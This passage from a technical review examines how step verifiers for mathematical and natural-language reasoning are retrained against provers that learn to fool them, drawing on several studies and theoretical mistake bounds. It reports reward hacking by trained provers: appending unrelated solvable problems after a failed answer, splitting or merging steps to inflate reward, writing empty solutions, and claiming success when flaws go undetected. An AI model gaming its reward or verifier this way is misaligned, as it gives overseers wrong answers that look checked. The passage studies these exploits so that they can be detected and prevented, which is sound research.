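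With the fix, the final critic trained only on attacks against the original critic. Accuracy fell the one time Chen and colleagues trained on attacks against a retrained critic. The second round's gain of 0.9 points is also about as large as the sampling error on 3,400 steps. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that one round of adversarial retraining helps, but weak evidence that repeating it helps.

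The opponent's win rates are a more direct measure of robustness. Retraining the critic cut the updated opponent's win rate by more than half, from 32.5% against the original critic to 13.2% against the retrained one. But this opponent had trained on games against the original critic and had no chance to adapt to the new one. Chen and colleagues report no win rate against the final critic, so its resistance to attack is unknown.

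### Higher accuracy with more accepted errors

The ProcessBench averages combine how often the critic accepts valid steps with how often it rejects invalid ones. Chen and colleagues report the two rates separately for PRM800K and for DeltaBench, whose steps come from reasoning models' long solutions. The table converts their figures into the percentages of valid and invalid steps that the critic accepts.

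| Critic | PRM800K, valid | PRM800K, invalid | DeltaBench, valid | DeltaBench, invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the games | 67.8 | 25.8 | 45.9 | 36.0 |
| After round 1 | 59.4 | 13.9 | 68.4 | 50.7 |
| After round 2 | 74.8 | 23.1 | 68.2 | 47.2 |

On DeltaBench, the critic's average accuracy rose from 54.9% to 60.5%, even though the share of invalid steps it caught fell from 64.0% to 52.8%. The average rose because the critic accepted many more of the valid steps. But a prover with two independent tries would get an invalid step past the final critic 72% of the time, compared with 59% for the original critic.

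On PRM800K, the first round made the critic stricter, nearly halving its false acceptance rate but also making it reject more valid steps. The second round reversed most of this change. The final false acceptance rate is only 2.7 points below the original, a small difference on 1,341 invalid steps. Most of the improvement over the original critic again comes from accepting more valid steps. A developer who saw only the averages would think the critic had steadily become better at catching errors.

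### Comparing the rewrite with the original

In Adversarially Trained Process Reward Models (APRM), published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Juneja and colleagues replaced the solver with fast automatic checks that compare the rewrite with the original step. The opponent learns to write errors that the verifier accepts, and the verifier learns to detect them. Their rewards aren't exact opposites, unlike the +1 and −1 in the critic's games.

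The checks begin with filters that keep the rewrite close to the original. It must be between half and twice as long as the original, and no more than 35% of the text may change. Its similarity to the original, as measured by a small language model, must be between 0.5 and 0.9. Further checks compare the formulas and numbers in the two steps, and look for illegal operations such as division by zero, theorems whose conditions don't hold, inconsistent units, and variables that have changed roles. The names, numbers and operators in the two steps must also overlap by 50% to 95%.

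Several of these checks show only that the rewrite differs from the original. Suppose the original step calculates that the chance of rolling an odd number is 1/3. A rewrite that calculates the chance of an even number, 2/3, has a different formula and different numbers but is equally valid. Checks that compare formulas and numbers would mark it wrong, so the opponent could earn rewards for valid steps, and the verifier would learn to reject them. As printed, the rule seems to require a rewrite to fail every mathematical check, including those for units and theorems. Very few wrong steps would fail them all, so the rule used in practice is presumably looser.

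The method would need a different labeller for ordinary language, which usually has no formulas to compare. The overlap rule would also exclude some of the errors that matter most. "The lawyer called the judge" contains the same names as "The judge called the lawyer", so the rule wouldn't count the swap as an error, because the overlap is 100%. If a step names only the pharmacist and the duty, replacing the pharmacist with the auditor leaves one shared name out of three, so the rule would exclude that error for falling below the 50% minimum.

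Juneja and colleagues also try to stop the opponent from repeating a single exploit. They penalize it for moving away from its starting model and give it a small reward for variety. They prove that, at the optimum, every rewrite the starting model could produce keeps some probability, but that probability can be small. With both terms weighted at 0.01, the values they list, if two rewrites start out equally likely and one earns 0.1 more reward, it would become about 150 times as common as the other.

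### What better solver accuracy can show

The main experiments used the trained verifier, APRM, to guide the search of four solvers. Juneja and colleagues report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over ReST-MCTS, which learns from data produced by tree search and was the strongest of the other trained verifiers. But the averages in their full results table don't match the benchmark scores beside them. For the solver Gemma-3-27B, the printed averages are 85.2 for APRM and 72.6 for ReST-MCTS, a gap of 12.6 points. The largest gap on any of the five benchmarks is 6.4 points, so no weighting of the benchmarks could produce a gap of 12.6. The plain means are 81.8 and 79.9. Across the four solvers, APRM leads by 1.8 to 2.9 points when plain means are used.

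Even a reliable gain in solver accuracy wouldn't show that the verifier had become more sound. During search, the verifier chooses among steps that an honest solver wrote. If that solver never swaps who warned whom, the verifier could accept every such swap without lowering the solver's accuracy. Accuracy can also rise because the verifier rejects fewer valid steps, as the critic did on DeltaBench.

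Training a solver with the verifier's score as a reward is a somewhat harder test, because it pushes the solver towards anything the verifier wrongly accepts. Gemma-3-12B reached 86.8% on MATH500, a standard mathematics test, after training with APRM's scores, compared with 83.0% with ReST-MCTS's scores and 80.0% with a reward for final answers alone. An easily exploited verifier might have made the solver worse, but the reward also included a term for the correct final answer, which would have discouraged many exploits.

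A stronger opponent seems to help here too. Juneja and colleagues tried models of 8 and 13 billion parameters in each role, and enlarging the opponent improved solver accuracy more than enlarging the verifier did. They suggest that a larger opponent exposes the verifier to a wider range of errors. In a separate test with the solver GPT-OSS-20B, removing the bonus for variety lowered scores by about 4 points on each of three benchmarks. Their convergence theorem relies on an optimiser for two-player games, and replacing it lowered scores by about 6 points.

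The opponent's errors became subtler as training went on. In one problem, a die's faces change after the first roll, depending on whether the result is odd or even. After 500 training steps, the opponent miscounted the odd faces. After 3,000, it correctly calculated the chance of a 2 in each case but took the unweighted average of the two chances, 1/4. The cases aren't equally likely, and the correct answer is 2/9. Every calculation in the rewrite is right, so a verifier has to follow the reasoning to find the mistake.

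The verifier still missed a recurring error in which a solver applies a theorem without checking its conditions. One solver used the alternating series test on a series whose terms don't alternate in sign. Another used Jensen's inequality beyond the range where the curve bends downwards, which the inequality requires here. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their opponent can't easily produce such errors, perhaps because it is too small. The automatic check for theorem conditions can't help if the opponent never writes a step that violates those conditions.

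Outside mathematics, the same mistake is applying a rule to a case it doesn't cover. The clinic's rule is about warning a *colleague*, but a verifier with this weakness might accept that the pharmacist met the duty by warning a journalist. Legal and policy reasoning depends heavily on the conditions under which a rule applies, so an opponent for those subjects should be able to produce this kind of error.

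### Traces of the edit

A corrupted step may contain clues that have nothing to do with its validity. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) warn that synthetic changes can leave "superficial artifacts" for a verifier to exploit. They give this as a reason for avoiding such data but don't test the claim.

The concern is reasonable, because in both systems the valid and corrupted steps have different writers. In the critic's games, solvers wrote the valid steps and the opponent wrote the invalid ones, so a critic could do well by recognising the opponent's habits, just as a verifier can learn to tell a helpful prover's style from a sneaky one's. This might explain the DeltaBench result. Reasoning models wrote both the valid and the invalid steps in DeltaBench, so a critic that looked for the opponent's habits would find few of them and accept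 more steps of both kinds. PRM800K would be less likely to reveal the problem, because the opponent had learned to imitate that dataset's incorrect steps. But DeltaBench's solutions are also much longer than those in the critic's training data, which could have had the same effect.

Developers could test for such clues by giving the small style classifier described earlier only the step itself. If it can separate valid from corrupted steps, they could have the opponent paraphrase correct steps too, check the paraphrases, and add them to the valid examples so that the opponent's style no longer predicts the label.

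PRISM, a method by Agrawal and colleagues, takes a later step from the same solution and treats it as an invalid continuation of the current one, so it needs no edited steps. For example, a solution to a quadratic equation might give the final root before the simplifications that lead to it. PRISM counts that step as wrong because it comes too early, even though the root is correct. This expanded about 26,000 training pairs from PRM800K to roughly 220,000 without new human labels.

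These labels suit a verifier that checks whether a step comes at the right time, but not one that checks entailment. In a correct version of the clinic proof, the last step is that the pharmacist cannot face discipline. If a prover writes this directly after the three premises, PRISM's rule labels it invalid, although the premises still entail it. Training on such labels would teach the verifier to reject valid reasoning that skips a step.

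PRISM trains the verifier to score the valid step of each pair above the invalid one. On PRMBench, a benchmark of labelled steps, the share of invalid steps the verifier accepted fell from 69.3% to 47.1%, while the share of valid steps it rejected rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. The extra data and the pairwise objective each had much less effect alone. The verifier accepted 67.0% of invalid steps when trained on the extra data with the usual objective, and 61.1% when trained with the pairwise objective on a smaller dataset that lacked the extra data. On ProcessBench, a score that combines both kinds of error rose slightly on the easiest of the four problem sets and fell on the other three. At least on this benchmark, the verifier seems to have become stricter without getting better at telling valid steps from invalid ones.

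None of these experiments compares later steps with corrupted ones, so they don't show whether artifacts do any harm. PRISM also discards every pair in which the verifier scores the invalid step higher, because such pairs are hard to learn from. But these pairs fool the verifier most badly, and the loop is meant to find and train on them, so PRISM is better suited to improving the starting mixture than to replacing an opponent.

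### Law, science and ordinary inference

There is little work on corrupting steps outside mathematics, and no published system appears to train an opponent to corrupt steps in legal reasoning or entailment trees. Juneja and colleagues tested their verifier on college science problems, where it raised two solvers' accuracy by 1.2 and 1.7 points over ReST-MCTS. But those problems are mostly calculations, and they had trained the opponent on mathematics.

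The work closest to entailment starts from formal logic. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, generate a chain of symbolic steps that a theorem prover has verified, then use a template to corrupt one step. For most kinds of error, the prover confirms that the new conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps. They then recalculate the later steps as if the corrupted conclusion were true, and a language model translates the original and corrupted chains into English with the same background story, such as one about whether a pastry chef took over the family bakery.

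This labelling method tests whether a conclusion follows, which neither the solver test nor the comparison with an original step does directly. But the errors come from a fixed list of eleven types, none of which swaps the people in a relationship. More than half of the 20,000 training examples confuse "and", "or" and "one or the other but not both". About 6% of the errors are steps that repeat an earlier inference, which an entailment verifier should accept.

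Chi and Wang tested the trained verifiers by having them choose the best of eight answers from a language model. With answers from Llama 3.1, training raised accuracy from 72.9% to 77.2% on ANLI and from 62.0% to 72.1% on HANS, the word-overlap test. Some ability to judge ordinary inferences seems to carry over from the logic examples. But taking the most common of the eight answers gave 79.0% and 81.1%. With answers from a Qwen model, this vote also beat the verifier on ANLI, but the vote did much worse than the verifier on HANS. One entry in the full results is impossible because it puts the best achievable score for eight answers below the score of the vote. The exact figures therefore need some caution.

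In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked with a wider range of subjects, including law, history and philosophy. They used a language model to insert errors into correct solutions, such as a false assumption or a misreading of the question, and produced 73,829 corrupted steps. The model also generated an explanation of why each new step was wrong, but they describe no separate check of these explanations. Adding the corrupted steps to the training data didn't significantly improve the verifier overall, though it did help in subjects far from mathematics when the verifier's scores were used to weight a vote among answers. The corrupting model wasn't trained on the verifier's mistakes, so this result doesn't show whether a trained opponent would do better.

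In law, *LegalReasoner* (2025) trains a step verifier without corrupting any steps. It rates each step for correctness, progress and potential to lead to a good judgment, then uses the lowest rating as the label. A legally sound step that makes no progress therefore gets a low score, so this verifier also mixes validity with usefulness.

A developer could combine the theorem prover's labels with a trained opponent. The opponent would choose which part of a symbolic step to change, and the theorem prover would check whether the new conclusion still followed before a language model put it into English. In the clinic example, the opponent could replace the pharmacist with the auditor in the formula for step A, and the theorem prover would confirm that the premises don't support the new conclusion. Labeling the step wouldn't require a solver or reference wording. The translation would be the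 weak point, because an ambiguous English sentence could turn an invalid formula into a reasonable inference. People would still have to check a sample of the English steps, especially those that fooled the verifier.

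## Retraining on the mistakes of the prover in use

A developer can also run the loop without a dedicated opponent. Training or searching against a verifier moves the prover towards whatever the verifier accepts, and the mistakes the verifier accepts can become its next training data. The variant that Kirchner and colleagues trained only for convincingness worked this way. The accepted mistakes are the ones the verifier will encounter in use, and finding them takes no extra work. But the prover stops exploring once it has an exploit that scores well, so one exploit can make up most of the data while others go undetected.

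### How a rare error becomes a common output

Suppose a prover can't solve a certain problem, but one in every 1,000 of its answers fools the verifier. The verifier looks excellent on sampled answers. Now suppose each stage of training doubles the odds that an answer is accepted. After ten stages, about half of the prover's answers to that problem fool the verifier, and after twenty, 99.9% do.

On a problem that the prover already solves 10% of the time, the same exploit levels off at about 1% of answers, because correct answers become more frequent just as fast. Exploits take over mainly on problems where the prover can't earn the reward with correct answers. They can then spread to easier problems, since the same model answers both.

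*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses a mathematical model of this process to derive the conditions under which the verifier's reward rises while correctness falls. It also proposes a correction to the prover's training, based on audits of some of the prover's responses. In contextual bandits (simple problems with one choice per case), the correction reduced exploits and increased correctness.

A good score on a fixed test set is weak evidence that a verifier will stay accurate while a prover trains against it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) trained a prover against a small fine-tuned verifier that had done well in static tests. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o independently judged the prover's answers to 1,000 training questions. The prover's answers changed during training while the verifier stayed fixed, and after about 450 iterations the verifier's rewards diverged sharply from GPT-4o's.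 The prover's accuracy eventually collapsed.

The same thing can happen outside mathematics, though a better verifier helps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, with a verifier deciding which criteria on a list each answer met. With the stronger of two verifiers, a panel of reference models rejected 15% to 21% of the medical criteria that the verifier newly credited, and 19% to 28% of the science ones. These shares did not rise during training. They may partly reflect ordinary disagreement, because the verifier matched the panel on only 92% of judgements to begin with. Counting only newly credited criteria also selects cases where the verifier may have erred in the prover's favour.

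### Appended problems and inflated steps

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, give the most detailed account of what happens when a prover is trained against a fixed step verifier. They had a 32-billion-parameter model check each step of about 64,000 mathematics solutions 16 times, and trained a 14-billion-parameter verifier on the majority verdict for each step. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter prover using this verifier's judgement as the reward.

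At first, the reward depended only on the verifier's final verdict on the whole response. The prover learned to follow a failed attempt at the problem with an unrelated problem that it could solve. In one case, it had to find how many minutes a walk took, including a coffee stop. It answered 2.5 instead of 204, then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −1/2, and received the maximum reward. Verifiers that judged each step gave nearly every response full reward within 50 to 100 training steps, while the prover's accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero. A verifier that judged only the final answer did not fail until about step 400.

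The patch was a format rule that gave a response no reward unless it had exactly one answer section and one boxed result, with no text after the answer. Rahman and colleagues report no further exploit of the final verdict once this rule was in place. The best prover trained this way averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for one rewarded for matching the known answers. Its answers evidently improved, but nobody checked the steps that the verifier was accepting by the end of training.

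The next exploit appeared when the reward included credit for individual steps. In one version, 40% of the reward was the share of steps the verifier marked correct, and the other 60% depended on the final verdict. Under this rule, a failed solution with two wrong steps out of ten earns 0.32. If the prover splits the correct steps until there are 40 steps, the same solution earns 0.38. The prover learned to do this even on problems it got right. One solution about number bases had 19 steps at training step 80, but a later solution to the same problem had 39, with separate steps for remarks such as "97 is another number in base *b*".

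Another version of the reward credited only steps whose verdict agreed with the outcome of the whole solution. It also led to inflation, because the verifier did poorly on very long solutions and marked few of their steps wrong. Rahman and colleagues treat a penalty on the number of steps as the remedy for this, and reward only the final verdict in their main experiments.

Dividing each step's reward by the number of steps led to the opposite exploit, in which the prover put its whole solution into a single step. For example, if each step of a correct 20-step solution gets a reward of 1/20 and a correct one-step solution gets 1, the average reward over all 21 steps is about 0.095. Training strengthens what scores above average, so it discourages all 20 steps of the longer solution, although every one is correct. This reward was an alternative rather than a later patch, so the two exploits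 did not follow one another in a single run.

NLProofS, the entailment-tree system described earlier, scores a proof by its weakest step. This removes the incentive for inflation, because extra valid steps can't raise the minimum. But it leaves an incentive to skip steps, since each additional step could lower the score.

None of these patches retrained the verifier. That was probably the better choice for appended problems, since a format rule blocks every response that contains one, while retraining would only have made such responses less likely to pass. But format rules work only for exploits that a program can recognise. No format rule would reject step A of the clinic proof, because it has the right number of premises and a single conclusion.

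### Checking the verifier's objections

In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek retrained the verifier on a prover's output. The system writes and checks mathematical proofs in ordinary prose, so it is closer to natural-language entailment than systems that work on numerical answers are, but it judges whole proofs rather than separate steps.

The first training set came from 17,503 competition problems that require proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs, giving 1 if the proof was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its logic was sound but it had minor errors or omitted details, and 0 if it had fatal flaws. The verifier listed each proof's problems and then scored it, and its reward was higher the closer its score was to the expert's. A score of 0.5 would suit the correct version of step A in the clinic proof, which leaves one premise unstated.

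A verifier could also earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while citing invented flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the verifier's critiques, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to do the same. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating raised the average quality of its critiques from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. The meta-verifier also produced these quality figures, so some of the gain may come from the verifier learning to get high ratings without writing better critiques.

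The prover then trained with the verifier's score as its reward. As it improved, it wrote proofs whose flaws the verifier could miss in a single attempt, and these became the next training data. The researchers labelled them as follows:

1. The verifier analyses each proof several times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a flaw, the meta-verifier checks that report several times, and the report stands if most of the checks confirm it.
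3. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score stand, the proof receives that score.
4. If no reported flaw stands, the proof counts as correct. The researchers discard unclear cases or send them to experts.

Confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one, and the method relies on this. A labeller may overlook that the auditor only received the warning, but can check this quickly once somebody points it out. The meta-verifier also helps keep valid steps from filling the fooling set, because it checks whether reported flaws are real.

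Repeating the analysis helps only with flaws that the verifier sometimes detects. If each analysis has an independent 5% chance of catching a flaw, at least one of 64 analyses will catch it 96% of the time. But if the verifier always misses a certain kind of flaw, step 4 will label the proof correct, and retraining on that label would reinforce the exploit.

In the last two iterations, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with expert judgements but give no rate of agreement. They also report no false acceptance rate for any iteration, so their results can't show whether each retraining made the verifier harder to fool.

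The reward encouraged the prover to report its mistakes, because 24% of it depended on how accurately the prover assessed its own proof. If the verifier detected the flaws in a worthless proof, the prover could earn 0.24 by reporting them and nothing by claiming success. If the verifier missed the flaws, the prover could earn the full reward of 1 by claiming success, so the reward favored honesty only where the verifier was already reliable.

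The best evidence for the final verifier is how well it selected proofs for recent competition problems. For each problem, the system started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and refined the best for up to 16 rounds. Experts graded the highest-scoring proofs and judged that they fully solved 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks.

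That is a demanding test, since the prover had been trained to get the verifier's approval and the search then selected the proofs the verifier scored highest. If the verifier had a common, easy exploit, the search would probably have selected much worse proofs. But the sample is small, and the prover was trying to solve the problems. A prover trying to fool the verifier might still find wrong proofs that pass all 64 checks.

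### Entailment trees and labelled prover output

Researchers working on entailment trees labelled their provers' mistakes several years earlier, on a much smaller scale. Yang and colleagues contrast the automatic negatives in NLProofS with the annotated negatives that TeachMe's verifier learned from. Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark (2022) describe TeachMe in *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems*. It runs on the Entailer model, and the annotated steps come from Entailer's training data.

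Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, began with a model trained only on the valid steps of EntailmentBank. They asked it to prove the three wrong answers to each of 1,313 multiple-choice science questions. Every such proof must contain a false premise or an invalid inference, because its conclusion is false. In one proof, the model concluded that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs, which is a valid step from a false premise.

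Crowd workers judged the premises and the inference separately, with three people per proof and three more if there was no majority. They labelled 3,673 proofs, which gave 3,391 usable judgements of inferences. This amounts to one round of the loop, except that no verifier filtered the model's proofs. The data therefore shows the prover's mistakes, but not which of them would have fooled a verifier.

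The error analysis includes steps that fooled the trained verifier. Tafjord and colleagues examined 51 questions that the model answered correctly when asked directly but got wrong when it relied on its proofs. They attributed 47% of these failures to faulty reasoning. The largest group, 20% of the failures, involved steps that nearly repeated the conclusion, which are circular but may be valid as entailments. The other 27%, about 14 cases, included non sequiturs and general rules applied to exceptions, such as the argument that strawberries often have seeds inside because fruits often do. These would have been ideal data for a second round, but the researchers froze the model after the first.

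TeachMe also kept the model frozen and stored users' corrections in a memory. When users corrected a false belief, the system would retrieve the correction for similar questions. Users could also add a bad inference to a list of blocked ones. Corrections by simulated users raised accuracy on one set of science questions from 72.6% to 77.0%, but those corrections supplied missing facts and didn't teach the verifier to judge inferences. Blocking an inference may not prevent the same mistake in different words. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues found that the verifier still sometimes accepted bad inferences.

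Weir and colleagues came closer to the full loop. They took about 24,000 steps from their own prover's searches in each of two domains, science questions and questions about Wikipedia articles. They had GPT-4 label the steps under detailed rules, trained smaller verifiers on those labels, and put the verifiers back into the prover.

The retrained RoBERTa verifier became very strict. On expert-labelled science steps, it accepted 57% of the valid ones, while GPT-4, its teacher, accepted 90%. Of the steps RoBERTa accepted, 68% were valid, compared with 55% for GPT-4. If 27% of the science steps were valid, as in the whole expert-labelled dataset, RoBERTa accepted about 10% of the invalid steps and GPT-4 about 27%.

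With the retrained verifiers, the prover's accuracy rose from 72.8% to 79.2% on science questions with a curated set of facts, and from 46.1% to 51.3% on the Wikipedia questions. Proof quality also rose by about four points in both settings. But GPT-4 scored that quality under the same rules it had used to label the training data, so a verifier that learned GPT-4's consistent mistakes would also raise the score. Weir and colleagues did not run a second round, which would have meant labelling the steps the new verifiers accepted and retraining on them. The evidence from entailment trees covers only the first round, before the verifier has become good enough to make labelling difficult.

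### Training both models together

Newer systems often train the prover and the verifier together. In *RL Tango* (2025), Zha, Gao and colleagues updated the verifier once for every three updates to the prover. Both models had 7 billion parameters, but the prover started from a model specialised in mathematics and the verifier from a general model that was weaker at mathematics. The verifier judged every step and then the whole solution, but the researchers rewarded it only for correctly judging whether the solution reached the known answer (1 point) and for following the required format (up to 0.8 points more).

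Early on, most of the prover's solutions were wrong, so the verifier learned to reject everything. Zha and colleagues fixed this by giving more weight to correct or incorrect solutions, whichever were rarer. The final verifier scored 43.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 32.6 for a standard model of the same size and family without this training.

One experiment tested whether joint training mattered, using a toy task in which each step extracts the last letter of a word. When the prover was frozen, the verifier soon stopped improving. The prover did worse with a frozen verifier than with no verifier. But the frozen verifier was inaccurate from the start, so the experiment doesn't show how a good frozen verifier would compare. The verifiers also checked solutions from different provers, so their scores aren't fully comparable.

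Training gave the prover little reward for exploiting the verifier. Most of the reward came from the known answer, and the weight on the verifier's step judgements fell from 0.1 to 0.001 during training. This was a sensible precaution, but it makes the system a weak test of the verifier's soundness.

Joint training can also lead the prover to make the verifier's task easier instead of writing correct solutions. *V1* (2026) uses a single objective to train both solution writing and pairwise comparison. If a pair can contain two wrong solutions, the prover may start writing empty ones, because the verifier easily gets a reward for scoring them near zero. *V1* therefore trains the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct solution.

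*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) studies a related problem in a model that checks its own answers against a list of requirements. The same weights produce and check the answers, so training can raise the reward by making the verifier more lenient, without improving the answers. Training the verifier on trusted labels and replayed examples did not fully prevent this. The researchers added a penalty for marking a requirement as met when the answer failed it. Separate weights would stop training from raising the reward this way, but the prover could still exploit a separate verifier's errors.

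### Continuous updates or separate rounds

How often the verifier can be updated depends largely on where the labels come from:

| System | When the verifier updates | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|
| RL Tango | After every three prover updates | Known answers |
| Soft-SVeRL | Together with the prover | Trusted labels and replay |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Before each round of prover training | Experts, then repeated model checks |
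| Weir and colleagues | Once | GPT-4 |
| ScalePRM | Never during prover training | Majority votes collected beforehand |

Continuous updates give an exploit less time to spread before the verifier is trained on it, but they also provide fewer examples for each update. An exploit used in 0.1% of solutions appears about once in a batch of 1,000, so a single labelling mistake would carry as much weight. If the verifier learns to reject the exploit, the prover stops producing it, and the verifier may later forget how to reject it unless developers replay old examples.

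Retraining in separate rounds lets an exploit become common enough to supply plenty of examples, and gives experts time to label them. The verifier is also easier to test because it stays fixed during each round. But the prover may learn little except the exploit before the round ends. Nobody seems to have trained the same system both ways with the same labels and computing budget, so there is no direct evidence that either schedule produces a sounder verifier.

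Without known answers to label steps automatically, the clinic's developers would have to work in rounds or trust a model's labels. They could limit the damage by auditing the prover's accepted steps while it trains. A random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including an exploit that makes up 3% of those steps. But the verifiers in ScalePRM went from useful to fully exploited within 50 to 100 updates, so at that pace the developers would have to audit every few updates.

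## Whether the supply of exploits runs out

Most of the experiments described so far ran for only a few rounds. If developers kept retraining the verifier, would provers eventually run out of steps that fool it? A counting argument suggests that they must, but a game with just two exploits can go on for ever. Both arguments are correct, but under different assumptions about what the verifier remembers and can learn.

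### Counting the candidates

Suppose developers have 1,000 candidate verifiers, such as a fixed collection of language models (an example from Balcan and colleagues). Suppose also that one candidate judges every step correctly and that every label is right. The developers deploy one candidate. If a prover gets it to accept an invalid step, they discard every candidate that accepts that step and deploy one of the rest. They never discard the correct candidate, and they discard at least one other each time, so provers can fool them at most 999 times.

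Majority voting makes this limit much lower. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) analyses a verifier that accepts a step if most of the surviving candidates accept it. Whenever this verifier makes a mistake, at least half of the survivors made the same mistake, and the developers can discard every candidate that did. Nine mistakes are enough to reduce 1,000 candidates to one. In general, the limit is log₂|*H*| mistakes, where *H* is the set of candidates. It counts both false acceptances and wrong rejections, and it holds even if the prover chooses each step after seeing all the earlier verdicts.

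For a neural network, though, every setting of the weights is a candidate. A verifier with 7 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, has up to 2 to the power of 112 billion settings, so the same argument allows up to 112 billion mistakes. The real number is presumably far lower, because many settings give identical verdicts and pretraining rules out most of the bad ones, but we can't work out how much lower by counting settings. After twenty rounds of human attacks limited to just ten paragraphs, the best RoBERTa model still misjudged about 16% of new sentences about those paragraphs.

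The loop also provides less feedback than the argument requires. It labels only the steps that the verifier accepts, so the verifier is never corrected for rejecting valid steps. Learning theorists call this apple tasting, because a sorter who can judge apples only by tasting them learns nothing about the ones thrown away. With such feedback, majority voting still limits false acceptances to nine, but the verifier could reject the same valid step for ever. Developers can avoid this by labelling a sample of the rejected steps too.

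### The price of never being fooled

A more cautious verifier could accept a step only if every surviving candidate accepts it. The correct candidate always survives, so this verifier never accepts an invalid step. But it rejects a valid step if even one surviving candidate does, and the mistake may eliminate only that candidate. With 1,000 candidates, it may reject up to 999 valid steps before only the correct candidate remains.

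Balcan and colleagues found a similar price in 2025 for verifiers that learn from a batch of examples. With 1,000 candidates, their weaker goal, an error rate below 10% on a fixed distribution, takes about 115 labelled examples for 99% confidence. For a verifier that never accepts faulty reasoning and learns from one random correct solution to each training problem, their proof requires

(|*H*| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (ηε)

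examples. Here η is the share of correct solutions that the verifier may reject, ε is the share of problems on which it may do worse than that, and δ is the chance that the whole procedure fails. With η and ε both at 10% and the same confidence, this comes to about 70,000 examples.

They also prove that, in general, no learning method can avoid needing a number of examples proportional to |*H*|. Suppose the possible solutions to a problem fall into 1,000 equally large groups, one of which is faulty, and each candidate rejects a different group. A correct example shows only that its own group is not faulty, so after 250 examples, at least 750 groups are still untested. A verifier that accepts half of the correct solutions must accept at least 250 untested groups, so it has at least a one-in-three chance of accepting the faulty one.

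A single labelled example from the faulty group would have settled the matter. This is a strong theoretical argument for the retraining loop, because one invalid step that fools the verifier can be as useful as hundreds of valid examples.

For some kinds of rules, a verifier can be perfectly sound without training on fooling steps, and still make few wrong rejections. Balcan and colleagues describe a verifier that has to learn which of *n* axioms a proof may use. Suppose the clinic has 40 written rules, an unknown selection of which is in force. There are about a trillion possible selections, but the verifier can start by rejecting every rule and accept a rule only after learning that it rejected a valid step that uses that rule. It will make at most 40 wrong rejections and no false acceptances.

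Listing the permitted rules works only if the verifier can reliably recognise which rule a step uses and whether it applies. Step A of the clinic proof uses a rule that is in force, but applies it to the auditor, who gave no warning. In ordinary language, the list therefore leaves the hardest part of checking entailment undone.

### A budget for false acceptances

*Verify to Amplify* also covers the cases between majority voting and perfect soundness. Its verifier has a budget of *k* false acceptances, which it may never exceed, and tries to keep its total number of mistakes as low as possible. For any set of *n* candidates, the best verifier makes no more than *m* mistakes in total, where *m* is the largest number that satisfies

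C(*m*, 0) + C(*m*, 1) + … + C(*m*, *k* + 1) ≤ *n*

and C(*m*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *m*. For 1,000 candidates, the formula gives these limits:

| False acceptances allowed | Most mistakes of both kinds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999 |
| 1 | 44 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 8 | 9 |

Allowing just one false acceptance cuts the worst case by more than 95%. Further allowances help much less.

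These limits apply to any 1,000 candidates, but a particular set may be much easier to learn. Balcan and colleagues measure the exact difficulty with the soundness-completeness Littlestone dimension, which describes how long an adversary can keep the verifier making mistakes.

The adversary's plan is a tree with a step at each node. The adversary labels the step invalid if the verifier accepts it and valid if the verifier rejects it, then follows the branch for that label, so the verifier is wrong at every node. At least one candidate must agree with all the labels along each path. For a budget of *k*, the dimension is the largest *m* for which some tree has at least *m* steps on every path with at most *k* false acceptances.

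They prove that this number is exactly the total that the best deterministic verifier can guarantee. To reach it, the verifier works out before each verdict how many more mistakes it could make if it wrongly accepted the step, which would use up one false acceptance from its budget, and how many if it wrongly rejected the step. It then chooses the verdict that, if wrong, would leave fewer further mistakes possible.

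The simplest example resembles the one with the faulty group of solutions. Suppose the clinic's prover uses 1,000 kinds of inference, exactly one of which is invalid, and each candidate rejects a different kind. If no false acceptances are allowed, the verifier has to reject every kind not yet confirmed as valid, so the adversary can cause 999 wrong rejections by presenting the valid kinds one after another. If one false acceptance is allowed, the verifier can accept everything until it is fooled, which reveals the invalid kind and prevents any further mistakes. The worst case falls from 999 mistakes to one, and allowing more false acceptances can't reduce it further.

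Accepting everything first is the better policy here unless one false acceptance does more harm than 999 wrong rejections. That might be true for a verifier that clears people of misconduct, but it is very unlikely for one that filters practice questions.

Other sets of candidates behave differently. In one example, each candidate corresponds to an unknown direction in *d*-dimensional space, so there are infinitely many. A budget of *d* − 1 false acceptances limits the total to at most *d* − 1 mistakes, but with any smaller budget there is no limit on the number of wrong rejections. If developers set the budget slightly too low, the verifier could therefore keep rejecting valid steps indefinitely.

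### Why recordings of an expert are not enough

Developers could use behaviour cloning instead of letting provers attack the verifier. They would record a prover working with an expert reviewer and train the verifier to copy the expert's verdicts. Balcan and colleagues construct a case in which behaviour cloning does much worse than training on the verifier's own exchanges with the prover.

The prover in the example draws on two collections of steps. The smaller has *n* kinds, a fixed share of which are invalid, and the much larger one has only one invalid kind. The prover rarely uses that kind at first, but if the reviewer rejects a valid step, the prover starts proposing it half the time. The expert never rejects a valid step, so the recordings never show this change in behaviour and probably contain no example of that invalid kind.

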